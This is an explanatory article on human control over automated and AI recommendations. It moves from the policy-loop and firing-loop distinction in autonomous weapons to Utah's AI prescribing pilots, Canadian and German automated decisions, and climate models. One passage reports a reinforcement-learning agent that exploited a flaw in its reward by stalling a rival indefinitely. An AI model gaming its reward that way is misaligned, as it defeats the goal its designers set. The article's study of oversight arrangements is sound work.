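# Human policy control over AI recommendations in civilian decisions

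## Where the idea of a policy loop comes from

Human policy control over AI recommendations means that people make or approve the rules an automated system follows, whether or not they examine each thing it does. The question of how useful this control is arises wherever software advises someone in authority. Judges receive risk scores, benefit offices receive fraud flags, doctors receive suggested diagnoses, and governments receive climate projections. In each setting, people can exert control both by deciding what rule the software applies and by reviewing its recommendation in a particular case before anyone acts on it.

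The vocabulary for separating those two points comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. In January 2016, The Conversation published an article on "meaningful human control", a phrase diplomats were using without agreeing on its meaning. The author argued that people who want such control may want to control either the rules a weapon mechanically follows or the execution of those rules. The author called the process that produces the rules the policy loop, and the process in which the weapon selects a target and engages it the firing loop. The policy loop runs first, but the author observed that discussion at the time dealt almost entirely with the firing loop.

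### In, on and off the loop

Three terms describe where a person stands in the firing loop, and the article illustrated each with a weapon. A person is in the loop when the machine cannot act without approval. Raytheon's Patriot anti-missile system selects a target under rules that people have defined, then waits for an operator to press a button. A person is on the loop when the machine will act unless someone stops it. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships against missiles, can run in this mode. Once the crew activates it, it selects and engages targets by itself but displays an abort button. A person is off the loop when they can neither approve nor veto the action. A mine, for example, explodes when something triggers it, and nobody approves the explosion or can stop it.

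People control a naval mine through the policy loop, but nobody is in its firing loop. Before the mine enters the water, people choose what will trigger it (contact with a hull, say, or a ship's magnetic field), where to lay it and whether to lay it at all. Those choices determine which ships are in danger. Afterwards the mine applies the same rule to every ship that passes, including ships that the people who laid it would have spared. The author accepted this combination for naval and anti-tank mines because they are long-established weapons, but treated it as exceptional. Patriot and Phalanx also have humans in the policy loop, since people wrote their rules. The author had to turn to fiction for a machine with nobody in either loop, and chose Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films.

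The author cared about the policy loop because a robot follows its programming mechanically. A soldier who receives a bad order may balk at it or read it narrowly, but a machine does neither, so whoever makes its rules determines much of what happens. The author therefore recommended that people be in both loops where the speed of combat permits. Where it does not, as when missiles are closing on a ship, people may have to be on the firing loop instead of in it. But taking people out of the policy loop "should be comprehensively and pre-emptively banned".

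The requirements for being in the policy loop are less clear. In some passages the author treated initiating the targeting rules as the element of control, as when programmers key rules into Patriot. In others the author considered it enough for people to approve the rules, whoever devised them, and objected to a robot that initiates rules without human review. An official who signs off on a machine-produced rule would meet the second standard but not the first.

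The article's one civilian example meets only the weaker standard. The author remarked in a single sentence that some non-military policy already has a human in the loop, because an AI model of the climate might recommend policies that people can then review and approve. The example is hypothetical, and the author named no government that works this way. The author also did not say who the reviewers are, and they could be the modellers, a ministry's economists or a legislature. It is unclear whether they can amend a recommendation and order a new run on other assumptions, or can only accept or reject it. The author did not discuss whether they would notice a bad recommendation.

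The carbon tax example also covers only the policy loop. People who review a recommendation to adopt the tax are in that loop because the recommendation is about a rule. Charging the tax to a particular factory happens later, in the execution loop, the civilian counterpart of the firing loop, where a person or system applies an existing rule to a particular case. Much civilian AI is used in the execution loop, scoring one defendant or claimant at a time, but the article gives no example of this.

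### Two meanings of "policy"

The word "policy" means different things in government and in AI research. In government, a policy is a rule that someone with authority adopts, can defend in public and can repeal. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, a policy is a mapping from situations to actions, which no authority adopts. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability that the system takes action *a* in situation *s*. Training adjusts π to raise the total reward the system can expect over time. The designers choose the reward but don't write π itself, and when π is a large neural network, nobody can simply read off what it will do.

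Suppose a city council resolves to keep its offices at 19 degrees as cheaply as possible, and installs a controller that learns how far to open each valve at each outdoor temperature. Councillors would call the resolution a policy, while engineers would use that word for the learned valve settings. The council can approve the resolution without seeing the settings.

In a system like Patriot, as the article describes it, the two meanings of "policy" nearly coincide, because programmers typed in the rules that people had chosen, and the machine uses those rules to get from a radar track to a target. The meanings diverge when a system learns its rules. The article describes such a system, a future AI that would create or discover its own rules through machine learning and then carry them out in its firing decisions. "Policy loop" and "human policy control" use the governmental meaning, so a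 claim that people control a system's policy can be true of the rule they adopted but false of the mapping the system learned.

### Control at the planning stage

A machine that follows rules mechanically will follow them even in cases the rule-makers did not foresee. Weapons specialists have argued over how much this matters. One position, known as the Dutch or "wider loop" approach, is that commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, judged this overly permissive. They argued that planning helps little with targets of opportunity, which nobody has identified when the mission begins. The approach also leaves the weapon free of human restraint after deployment, which they found deeply problematic where civilians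 are present.

They would, however, relax their usual standard for a target that commanders know about in advance and can map with reasonable certainty. They reason that people have in effect already made the targeting decision at the planning stage, though a person must still approve the attack. They also criticised applying a single strict procedure to every weapon, because a supervisor with a veto may be enough for defensive systems such as Phalanx. They ruled out a weapon that selects and attacks targets based on goals set at the planning stage, with no human involvement afterwards. Read literally, that description nearly fits the naval mine that the 2016 article allowed.

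Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted human control of weapons to prevent unlawful attacks, make someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. A commander who sets rules in advance can answer for them later, but cannot stop an error that appears only in a situation nobody planned for. Control through rules is therefore most useful where the people who make the rules can foresee the cases, and the same test applies outside war.

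Dutch advice has since become stricter. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), by AIV and CAVV, two councils that advise the Dutch government on international affairs and international law, recommends human control at every stage from design and procurement to deployment. It also calls for an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, which the councils described as the most important change from their 2015 report. This ban covers weapons that select and engage specific targets without human involvement, whereas the ban in the 2016 article applies to the making of the rules.

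American policy relies more heavily on decisions that people make beforehand. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains this as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, which does not have to include manual control of it. The directive does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote it, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the omission was intentional. Horowitz's example is again Phalanx. A commander authorises its use, and an operator switches it to automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person could track. Switching modes does not fit neatly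 into either loop, because the operator is not writing a targeting rule or approving a shot.

The directive works mainly by requiring officials to approve the weapon system as a whole. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. If later changes to the algorithms, intended targets or operating environment take the weapon outside what the officials approved, it needs both approvals again. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases are exempt from this senior review, and the directive does not cover mines. The requirement for new approval has the clearest civilian use, because approval of a rule means little once the software has changed beyond what the reviewers saw.

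These requirements may change. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that President Trump signed a memorandum on June 5, 2026 that directs the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Five days later, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law.

### Recommending and deciding

Horowitz would stop talking about loops, because the term suggests a continuous supervision that even conventional weapons lack. A British training tool on defence ethics, Principles into Practice's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, uses an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991 to illustrate the problem. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates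 how to intercept it. A human is in the loop if the loop includes the launch, but not if it includes only the missile's flight. "Human in the loop" therefore means very little until the speaker names the loop, which is a good reason to keep the 2016 article's two names.

Amoroso and Tamburrini used a five-level scale to separate software that supports a decision from software that makes one. They adapted it from Noel Sharkey, who also writes on autonomous weapons. The table restates the scale and adds an invented civilian parallel, an office that handles welfare claims.

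| Level | Weapon | Benefit claim | Role of the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | An officer reads the claim and decides | None in the decision |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | Software lists possible outcomes and the officer picks one | Decision support |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | Software proposes one outcome, which waits for the officer's approval | Decision support |
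| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can abort | The outcome takes effect unless the officer stops it | Automated decision under supervision |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | The outcome takes effect and no officer sees it | Automated decision |

The line between supporting a decision and making it falls between levels 3 and 4. If the officer does nothing, the claim stays undecided at level 3, but at level 4 the software's output becomes the decision. A decision support system is therefore software that gives a recommendation, score or forecast to a person who formally decides.

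The word "formally" matters in that definition because the scale ranks the powers people have, not how they use them. An officer at level 3 who approves every proposal produces the same outcomes as the software would at level 5. The scale also describes only the execution loop. An office at level 5 can have full human policy control if people wrote the eligibility rule and can change it, while one at level 2 can have very little if the options on the officer's screen come from a model whose aims and cut-offs nobody in the office chose.

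## How human review is arranged in civilian AI systems

Organisations arrange human review of AI recommendations in five main ways. A person may have to approve each recommendation before it takes effect, or the system may act unless someone objects. Reviewers may check only a sample of cases afterwards. Some organisations agree on a rule beforehand and let a system carry it out, while others review a case only if the person affected appeals.

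A system can move between these arrangements as its operators gain confidence in it. A Utah pilot that began on October 5, 2026 allows an AI from Nolla Health, a digital health startup, to write new prescriptions for acne. Physicians approve every case at first, but by the end of the pilot only a sample of cases is due to be reviewed.

### From approving every prescription to checking a sample

A patient who opens Nolla's app verifies their identity, gives consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. As ABC News reported in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the app then takes 10 to 15 minutes to produce a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

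In Nolla's first stage, which covers the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review each prescription, and both must approve it before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involved a side effect or that the AI passed to a person. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third cannot begin before December 28, 2026. The UN's methane alerts use a check similar to Nolla's first stage, in which analysts review each plume that a model detects before anyone sends a warning.

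Nolla can advance only if physicians agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time, no patient had a serious adverse event, and the state consents in writing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy adds in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the AI must not have missed any "hard stop", a condition under which it has to refuse to prescribe or hand the case to a clinician. If a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure occurs, Nolla must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription.

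These samples are small for the decisions that depend on them. If physicians agree with the AI on 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, that rules out only rates above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 500 patients, that limit falls to 0.6%. Serious reactions to acne creams are rare enough that a careless prescriber might well pass the same test. The office also writes that a pilot needs "hundreds of cases" before it can leave the approval stage, which is hard to reconcile with a stage of 100 patients.

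Agreement with physicians is also hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians agree with each other. In early data from Doctronic, a separate pilot that renews existing prescriptions, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical licensing board. But Nolla's physicians are judging a prescription the AI has already written, so some of their agreement may come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

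Sampling is much better at finding a repeated fault than at protecting a particular patient. Suppose the AI writes ten unsuitable prescriptions in a month and nobody complains about any of them. A random 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one. With 22 such prescriptions, the chance rises to 90%, but reviewers would still never see most of those patients' cases. Once reviewers spot a pattern, they can change the rules or return to approving every case.

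Late review is more useful here than for a weapon. A patient usually applies an acne cream for weeks, so a physician who finds a mistake at the weekly review can still change the treatment.

### Who chose the drugs

The AI chooses from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe oral medicines that act on the whole body, hormonal pills or isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must also block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have organ impairment or another reason to avoid the drugs. A cut-off of 3.5 on a scale dermatologists use, where 4 is the worst score, also excludes severe acne.

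Nolla proposed the rules for its pilot, and state officials approved them. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a contract with Nolla and the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The contract incorporates Nolla's final proposal and safety protocol, and allows the company to provide only the services the proposal describes. Either Nolla or the office's director can suggest an amendment, but every party must sign it.

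Before an agreement is signed, outside clinicians and a working group from the medical licensing board comment on each proposal, and the applicant then revises it, usually several times. The revisions can include changes to the list of drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the applicant also gives officials a demonstration version to test and attack, and the two sides then negotiate the terms. The office describes Nolla's drugs as "pre-approved" but does not say who first suggested each one.

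Nolla's staff are in the policy loop by the stricter standard in the 2016 article on autonomous weapons, which requires people to initiate the rules. State officials meet the weaker standard, because they approved what the company drafted. Their approval is qualified, however, because the contract states that the agreement is not an endorsement or approval of Nolla's use of AI. The office describes such an agreement as a decision that a use is "worth studying under supervision". Officials have approved the conditions of an experiment, so patients should not take their signatures as a finding that the product is safe.

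A physician is responsible for each prescription, which carries their licence and identification number, even once the AI issues prescriptions directly. By the sampling stage, a physician may be the official prescriber for patients whose cases no doctor has read.

Nolla's hope of treating younger patients illustrates the difference between the two loops. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, said the service might one day accept patients from the age of 13. A physician who reviews prescriptions cannot make that exception for one teenager. The company would have to persuade the state to amend the agreement, and the new age limit would then apply to everyone. The agreement expires after 12 months, but the office can extend it twice, for a year each time, or end it at any time.

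### Acting unless someone objects

Utah's older pilots, with Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI, cover refills of prescriptions that a clinician has already written. At first a physician reviews every refill. Once a company meets its benchmarks and the state agrees, the process changes:

1. The patient passes an identity check and the system verifies the existing prescription.
2. The AI assesses whether a refill is appropriate. If the information conflicts or the case is too complex, it refers the patient to a physician.
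3. Otherwise the AI sends the refill straight to a pharmacist.
4. The pharmacist fills it, or escalates it to a physician at the company.

In this second phase, the patient gets the refill if the pharmacist sees no problem, and no physician has to approve it. Forecasters at the Weather Company can similarly adjust forecasts that would otherwise go out automatically.

This arrangement depends on the objector noticing a problem. A pharmacist may catch an interaction with another drug, but has not heard the patient's answers to the AI's questions. The office says it designs the refill pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible. That keeps costs down, but it also means the safeguard is mostly the check pharmacists already made. The Doctronic pilot therefore adds further checks. The law firm Dinsmore reports in *The Chatbot Will See You Now* that a physician verifies the first 250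 renewals in each class of drug, and that reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%.

Those 250 renewals used to be counted across all drugs, so a company could have completed nearly all of them with one familiar type of medicine and then started issuing refills for others that physicians had barely checked. Under the revised agreement, each group of drugs must qualify separately. The parties also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, butalbital (a sedative found in some headache medicines) and flecainide (which treats irregular heartbeats). A pharmacist could not have made either change by objecting to a single refill.

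According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the medical licensing board's 14 members signed a letter of concern about the pilot on April 20, 2026. The state replied the next day. The board does not review refills, so its influence is over the terms of the pilots, which its working group now discusses regularly with the office.

### Agreeing on the rule in advance

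In some settings a person cannot usefully review each action, because events move too fast or go on for too long. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) considered this problem for weapons and proposed a solution modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Commanders would write an "advance control directive" for an autonomous system after watching it in simulations and exercises. Devitt argued that careful deliberation cannot be sped up, so people should do it before the pressure starts. The proposal also covers operations so slow that human supervisors would lose concentration. Devitt left open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for this to work.

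Aid agencies use the same idea for floods. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, sets up frameworks under which an emergency fund pays out when a forecast passes an agreed threshold, before the disaster peaks. Its 2020 framework for Bangladesh had two thresholds for the Jamuna river. Agencies would begin preparing when a global flood model gave a more than 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood. The fund would release money when the national flood centre's five-day forecast put the river 0.85 metres above the official danger level at the Bahadurabad gauge. The forecasts passed both thresholds that July, and the fund released about $5 million. It released about $6 million under the Bangladesh framework in July 2024.

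The 2020 forecasts came from models that simulate the flow of water, not from AI that learns its own rules, but the arrangement would be the same with such AI. People choose the thresholds, projects and budget beforehand. Staff still have to read the forecast and send the money, but they are not supposed to reopen the decision. Whoever sets the threshold also chooses which mistakes will be more common, because a lower threshold triggers more payments for floods that never arrive, while a higher one misses more real floods.

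A naval mine works in much the same way, but a false alarm has very different consequences, since a family that receives cash before a flood that never comes can still use the money.

Automated insulin pumps are closer to Devitt's long, monotonous operations. A person with type 1 diabetes needs small changes in insulin day and night, too often to approve each one. With the Omnipod 5 pump, the patient and clinician choose a target for blood glucose, such as 110 milligrams per decilitre. A sensor sends a reading every five minutes, and the software predicts glucose levels and increases, reduces or pauses insulin delivery. The wearer can switch to manual mode at any time, which puts them on the execution loop while they are awake. When they are asleep, they depend on an alarm to wake them so they can intervene.

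However, the target is only part of the rule. The manufacturer wrote the software that turns readings into doses, and each time the wearer changes the pump, the software recalculates their baseline dose from their recent insulin use. Nobody approves the new baseline, although the wearer can stop the pump from using it by switching to manual mode. The wearer is in the same position as the councillors who set the office temperature without seeing the valve settings.

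### Waiting for an appeal

German tax offices can issue an income tax assessment without an official looking at the return. Section 155 of the Fiscal Code permits this when the case gives an official no reason to step in. Software sends the riskier returns, and some chosen at random, to staff. Taxpayers who want a person to consider something unusual can say so in a designated field on the form, and their return is then taken out of the fully automatic process.

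For everyone else, the computer's assessment stands unless the taxpayer objects, normally within a month. After an objection, the tax office must re-examine the whole case. Similarly, the person affected has to invoke their rights to human review under data protection law.

Appeals and random checks find different errors. Taxpayers who are charged too much have a reason to object if they notice, but those charged too little do not, so the office will learn of undercharges only through its own checks. Appeals also favour people who understand the assessment and have time to contest it, so a low number of objections is weak evidence that the assessments are correct.

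### Matching the human role to the harm

Utah reduces human review as evidence about a system accumulates. Canada's federal government instead ties the human role to the harm a system could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to assess a system before using it and to publish the result. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, from level 1 for decisions with little effect on people to level 4 for those with very high impact.

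Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making as it stood in April 2024, a system at level 1 or 2 could decide without direct human involvement, but a person had to make the final decision at levels 3 and 4. The law firm Osler, in *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, lists other duties that depend on the level, including staff training, backup plans and approval by a department's most senior official or the Treasury Board. People affected by an automated decision must be able to challenge it.

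The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive's rules to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even when an officer makes the final decision. This is sensible because an officer who relies on a score may add little to it. Departments must also redo the assessment when a system's functions or scope change, much as the Pentagon requires new approval for a weapon that has changed beyond what officials reviewed.

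This arrangement is weak because departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and their answers determine whether a person has to make the decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside experts to examine systems at levels 2 to 4. A system wrongly scored at level 1 does not get that examination, so the scoring errors that matter most are the most likely to go unnoticed. Publishing the results gives outsiders some chance to catch them. The level also applies to the system as a whole. A decision that is minor for nearly everyone else may seriously harm an applicant with unusual circumstances, but the score would not send that applicant's case to an officer.

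### Placing the systems in both loops

The grid below classifies each system by the human role in both loops. People are in the policy loop if they must make or approve a rule before the system uses it. They are on it if the system can change the rule by itself but they can stop the change, and off it if they can neither approve nor stop the change. Some systems appear more than once because the human role changes over time or differs between parts of the rule.

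| | In the policy loop | On the policy loop | Off the policy loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In the execution loop** | Nolla, first 100 patients; Utah refills, first phase; UN methane alerts; Canadian systems at levels 3 and 4 | None | None |
| **On the execution loop** | Utah refills, second phase; Weather Company forecasts; insulin pump (glucose target) | Insulin pump (baseline dose) | None |
| **Off the execution loop** | Nolla, weekly review and sampling; forecast-triggered aid; automatic German tax assessments; Canadian systems at levels 1 and 2 that decide alone | None | None |

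Almost every system is in the left-hand column, partly because that column covers very different kinds of control. A patient who picks a glucose target and a state agency that negotiates a list of drugs both count as in the policy loop, though the agency can change far more of what its system does. Patriot, Phalanx and the naval mine would also go in this column, one in each row. Forecast-triggered aid is in the bottom row because staff have agreed not to reconsider the payment, even though they could physically withhold it.

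The bottom row is just as mixed, with prescriptions that a physician will read within a week beside tax assessments that no official may ever read. The terms "in", "on" and "off" come from weapons, where a review after the shot cannot undo it, so they do not cover a person who reviews a decision after the system has acted but can still change the outcome.

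## Climate and environmental models that advise governments

The 2016 article on autonomous weapons described a hypothetical AI climate model whose policy recommendations people could review. Governments have taken advice from climate models for decades, but most of those are integrated assessment models rather than AI. They combine the economy, energy use and the climate so that researchers can compare climate policies or search for the best one. Economists and scientists write the equations and ordinary optimisation software solves them, whereas the newer AI weather models learn their rules from data.

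Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis*, describe two ways of using environmental models to inform policy. Usually, someone proposes a policy and the model projects its effects. For example, researchers used the GEMINI-E3 model to project emissions under the policies countries brought to the 2021 Glasgow climate conference. But researchers can also state a goal and have the software search for the policy that best meets it. The software then proposes the policy, while people choose the goal and the assumptions and can approve or reject the result.

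### From assumptions to a carbon tax

DICE, short for Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy, is the best-known model that searches for a policy in this way. The American economist William Nordhaus introduced it in 1992, and later won a Nobel prize for bringing climate change into economic models. DICE treats the world as a single economy and calculates its future a few years at a time. In simplified form, each step works as follows:

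1. Workers, machines and technology produce the world's output, Q.
2. Production causes emissions, E = σ(1 − μ)Q. Here σ is the carbon released per dollar of output, and μ is the share of emissions that policy prevents.
3. Emissions add carbon dioxide to the air, which raises the temperature to T degrees above its pre-industrial level.
4. Warming destroys a share of output. In the 2016 version this share is 0.00236T², which comes to about 2% of output at 3 °C and 8.5% at 6 °C.
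5. Preventing emissions also costs money, and the cost climbs steeply as μ approaches 1. People consume or invest whatever output is left.

The model then adds up everyone's welfare over several centuries:

W = Σ L(t) × U(c(t)) / (1 + ρ)^t

L(t) is the population in year *t*, c(t) is consumption per person, and U is the benefit a person gets from that consumption. The model discounts future welfare at the rate ρ. The software tries different paths for μ and investment until it finds those that maximize W. On those paths, the last dollar spent on cutting emissions prevents one dollar of future damage, valued in today's money. The recommended carbon tax is the price at which companies would cut emissions by that much.

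A finance minister who receives a model's recommendation for a carbon tax could have someone check the arithmetic. But the result also depends on assumptions that people chose before running the model, such as how much harm warming does, how quickly clean energy gets cheaper, and how much the future should count. The last of these has an unusually large effect.

### The discount rate

Suppose a policy would prevent $1 trillion of damage 100 years from now. To work out what that is worth today, economists divide it by (1 + r)^100, where *r* is the discount rate. They often calculate the rate with the formula

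r = ρ + ηg

where *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. The formula therefore gives two reasons to discount future damage: it happens later, and the people who suffer it will probably be richer.

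Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006, made assumptions that give a discount rate of about 1.4%, compared with about 5.5% for Nordhaus. The $1 trillion of damage is worth about $249 billion today at Stern's rate, more than 50 times the $4.7 billion or so it is worth at Nordhaus's. The table also shows results with their growth forecasts swapped, to separate their disagreement about values from their disagreement about facts.

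| Assumptions | ρ | η | g | r | Value today of $1 trillion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's growth forecast | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | $125 billion |
| Nordhaus, with Stern's growth forecast | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

If both men had expected growth of 1.3%, their answers would still differ about 14-fold, or about 26-fold with growth of 2%. Most of the gap therefore comes from ρ and η.

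Stern argued that a person's welfare should not count for less just because they are born later, and set ρ slightly above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus argued that the rate should match the returns people earn on investments. Otherwise, society might spend money on the climate that would have helped its descendants more if spent elsewhere. Modelers must choose the rate before running DICE, so its results cannot settle this disagreement.

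The recommended carbon tax changes by less than fiftyfold, because much of the damage from warming comes within 100 years. When Nordhaus ran DICE with Stern's values in 2007, the recommended tax for 2015 rose about tenfold. The choice of values also affects how much warming the model's best path allows. On the best path in the 2016 version, the world warms by about 3.5 °C by 2100. In 2020, Martin Hänsel and colleagues updated the model's climate science and damage estimates and ran it with many experts' views on how to weigh future generations. With about three-quarters of those views, the best path kept warming within 2 °C.

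From 2010, a group of US federal agencies averaged results from DICE and two similar models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Agencies used this figure to decide whether a regulation's benefits justified its costs. In the group's 2021 estimates, a tonne emitted in 2020 did $14 of damage at a discount rate of 5%, $51 at 3% and $76 at 2.5%. The first Trump administration had earlier cut the estimate to a few dollars, mainly by counting only damage within the United States and by using higher discount rates. The second Trump administration disbanded the group in January 2025.

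Officials chose these rates themselves, so they could change an assumption and get a new estimate. This gave them far more control than if they had seen only the figure of $51 and had to accept or reject it. It also let a new administration change the official cost of carbon without any new finding about the climate.

### Reinforcement learning inside climate models

Some researchers have replaced the ordinary solver with an agent, a program that uses reinforcement learning to choose actions in the simulated world. Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023) did this in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* with a deliberately simple model called AYS. It describes the world with three numbers: excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output, and the stock of knowledge about renewable energy. In the model, burning fossil fuels adds carbon, which slows growth, while using renewables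 builds knowledge that makes them cheaper.

This simulated world drifts towards one of two ends. Either output and renewable knowledge grow forever, or the economy stagnates on fossil fuels with a great deal of carbon in the air. From a starting point that resembles the present, doing nothing leads to stagnation. Each simulated year, the agent observes the three numbers and picks one of four actions:

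- do nothing
- halve the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels
- halve the rate of economic growth
- do both of these at once

The agent can recommend only what is on this short list, which doesn't include a carbon tax, whereas a language model asked to draft a climate law could propose almost anything. A government also can't simply order growth to halve.

Wolf's team compared three rewards. The first grew as the simulated world moved further from danger limits on carbon and output. The second was the same, except that taking either policy measure halved that year's reward and taking both cut it to a quarter. The third and simplest gave 1 point for reaching the sustainable end state, subtracted 1 for crossing a limit, and otherwise gave nothing.

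Most agents learned to do well on whichever reward they had. With all three rewards, the successful ones acted forcefully at the start, taking both measures in about three-quarters of the first 50 steps and supporting renewables alone in the rest. After that, their behavior depended more on the reward, and agents penalized for acting did nothing as often as they could. Some starting points seemed to guarantee failure. If the economy was large and knowledge of renewables was scarce, growth ran on fossil fuels until carbon crossed its limit.

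Wolf and colleagues connected these results to the case for early action on climate change. But agreement across three rewards supports that case only weakly, because every agent learned in the same small model. The researchers suspected that a bottleneck in the model forces any successful agent to begin in the same way.

#### When agents compete

A single agent in the AYS model represents a world government. *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) instead uses two to eight agents, each with its own economy and renewable knowledge, that share one atmosphere. When every agent was rewarded for staying away from the danger limits, they reached the sustainable outcome in over 90% of the longest runs, even when they started from different positions.

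With competing agents, the success rate fell sharply, to 7%, when one of the two was rewarded for economic output alone. That agent was not rewarded for pollution itself and regularly supported renewables, but the other agent could not offset its effect on the atmosphere. In another experiment, both agents had the climate-friendly reward, but the researchers shielded one economy from climate damage. The shielded agent earned more reward, and the pair reached the sustainable outcome less often. The researchers compared this to heavy polluters that rarely suffer the effects of their own emissions.

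The team also found a flaw in its reward. An agent facing a rival that tried to maximise carbon could earn more by slowing the rival down indefinitely than by reaching the sustainable end. The researchers dealt with this by discounting rewards by 1% for each year of delay, which is almost the same as setting ρ to 1% in DICE. A reward 100 years away then counts for 37% of the same reward today, compared with 90% under Stern's ρ and 23% under Nordhaus's. This discount is an ethical choice, but it appears in a table of training settings beside the learning rate, where an official reviewing the results is unlikely to look for one.

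A larger model, RICE-N, builds on RICE, the version of DICE that divides the world into regions, and lets those regions trade and negotiate. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a climate club, whose members agree to cut emissions and charge tariffs on goods from outsiders, could sustain itself in the configurations that researchers tested. Two different negotiation procedures led to quite different climates and economies from the same starting point. But when learning agents replace the older solver, nobody can guarantee that the answer is the best one available. Training again from a different random start may also produce a different answer, so a reviewer would need to see many runs.

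#### Whether governments have used it

A government would also want to know why an agent chose one action over another. Rudd-Jones and colleagues plotted how strongly each agent preferred its chosen action at each point in a run. In principle, a stronger preference marks a moment when the choice matters more. When two agents cooperated, their preferences were strong at the start and weaker as they passed close to the economic limit. The researchers doubted that such plots explain an agent's behaviour, because they summarise only part of what the neural network has learned.

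There is no sign that any government has based a policy on such an agent's output, and the researchers do not present their work as ready for that. Wolf (2022) concluded in *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* that much more work was needed first. The researchers who used several agents call their studies preliminary. Rudd-Jones and colleagues (2025) warned that the advice can only be as valid as the simulator, and that the choice of what to reward is largely up to the modeller. The modeller's discretion is one reason people raise democratic objections to AI in climate governance. The AI climate model in the 2016 article is still hypothetical ten years later.

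### How negotiators used RAINS

Older models that were not AI are more useful as evidence of how governments review a model's advice. Negotiators used RAINS, a model of air pollution in Europe, directly in writing a treaty. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, built it in the 1980s to study acid rain. Sulphur from power stations drifts across borders and falls on lakes and forests far away. A 1985 protocol required every country that joined to cut its sulphur emissions by the same 30%, regardless of cost or of where the sulphur landed. For the next protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, negotiators wanted cuts that would protect more of nature for the same money.

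RAINS combined the cost of cutting emissions in each country with estimates of where the wind carried them. It also used maps of critical loads, the amount of acid that the soil and water in each place can absorb without lasting harm. Given a limit on how much sulphur could fall on each square of the map, the software found the cheapest set of national cuts that met it:

minimise Σᵢ Cᵢ(Eᵢ), subject to Σᵢ tᵢⱼEᵢ ≤ Dⱼ for every square *j*

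Cᵢ(Eᵢ) is the cost to country *i* of reducing its emissions to Eᵢ, tᵢⱼ is the fraction of those emissions that lands in square *j*, and Dⱼ is the deposition limit for that square.

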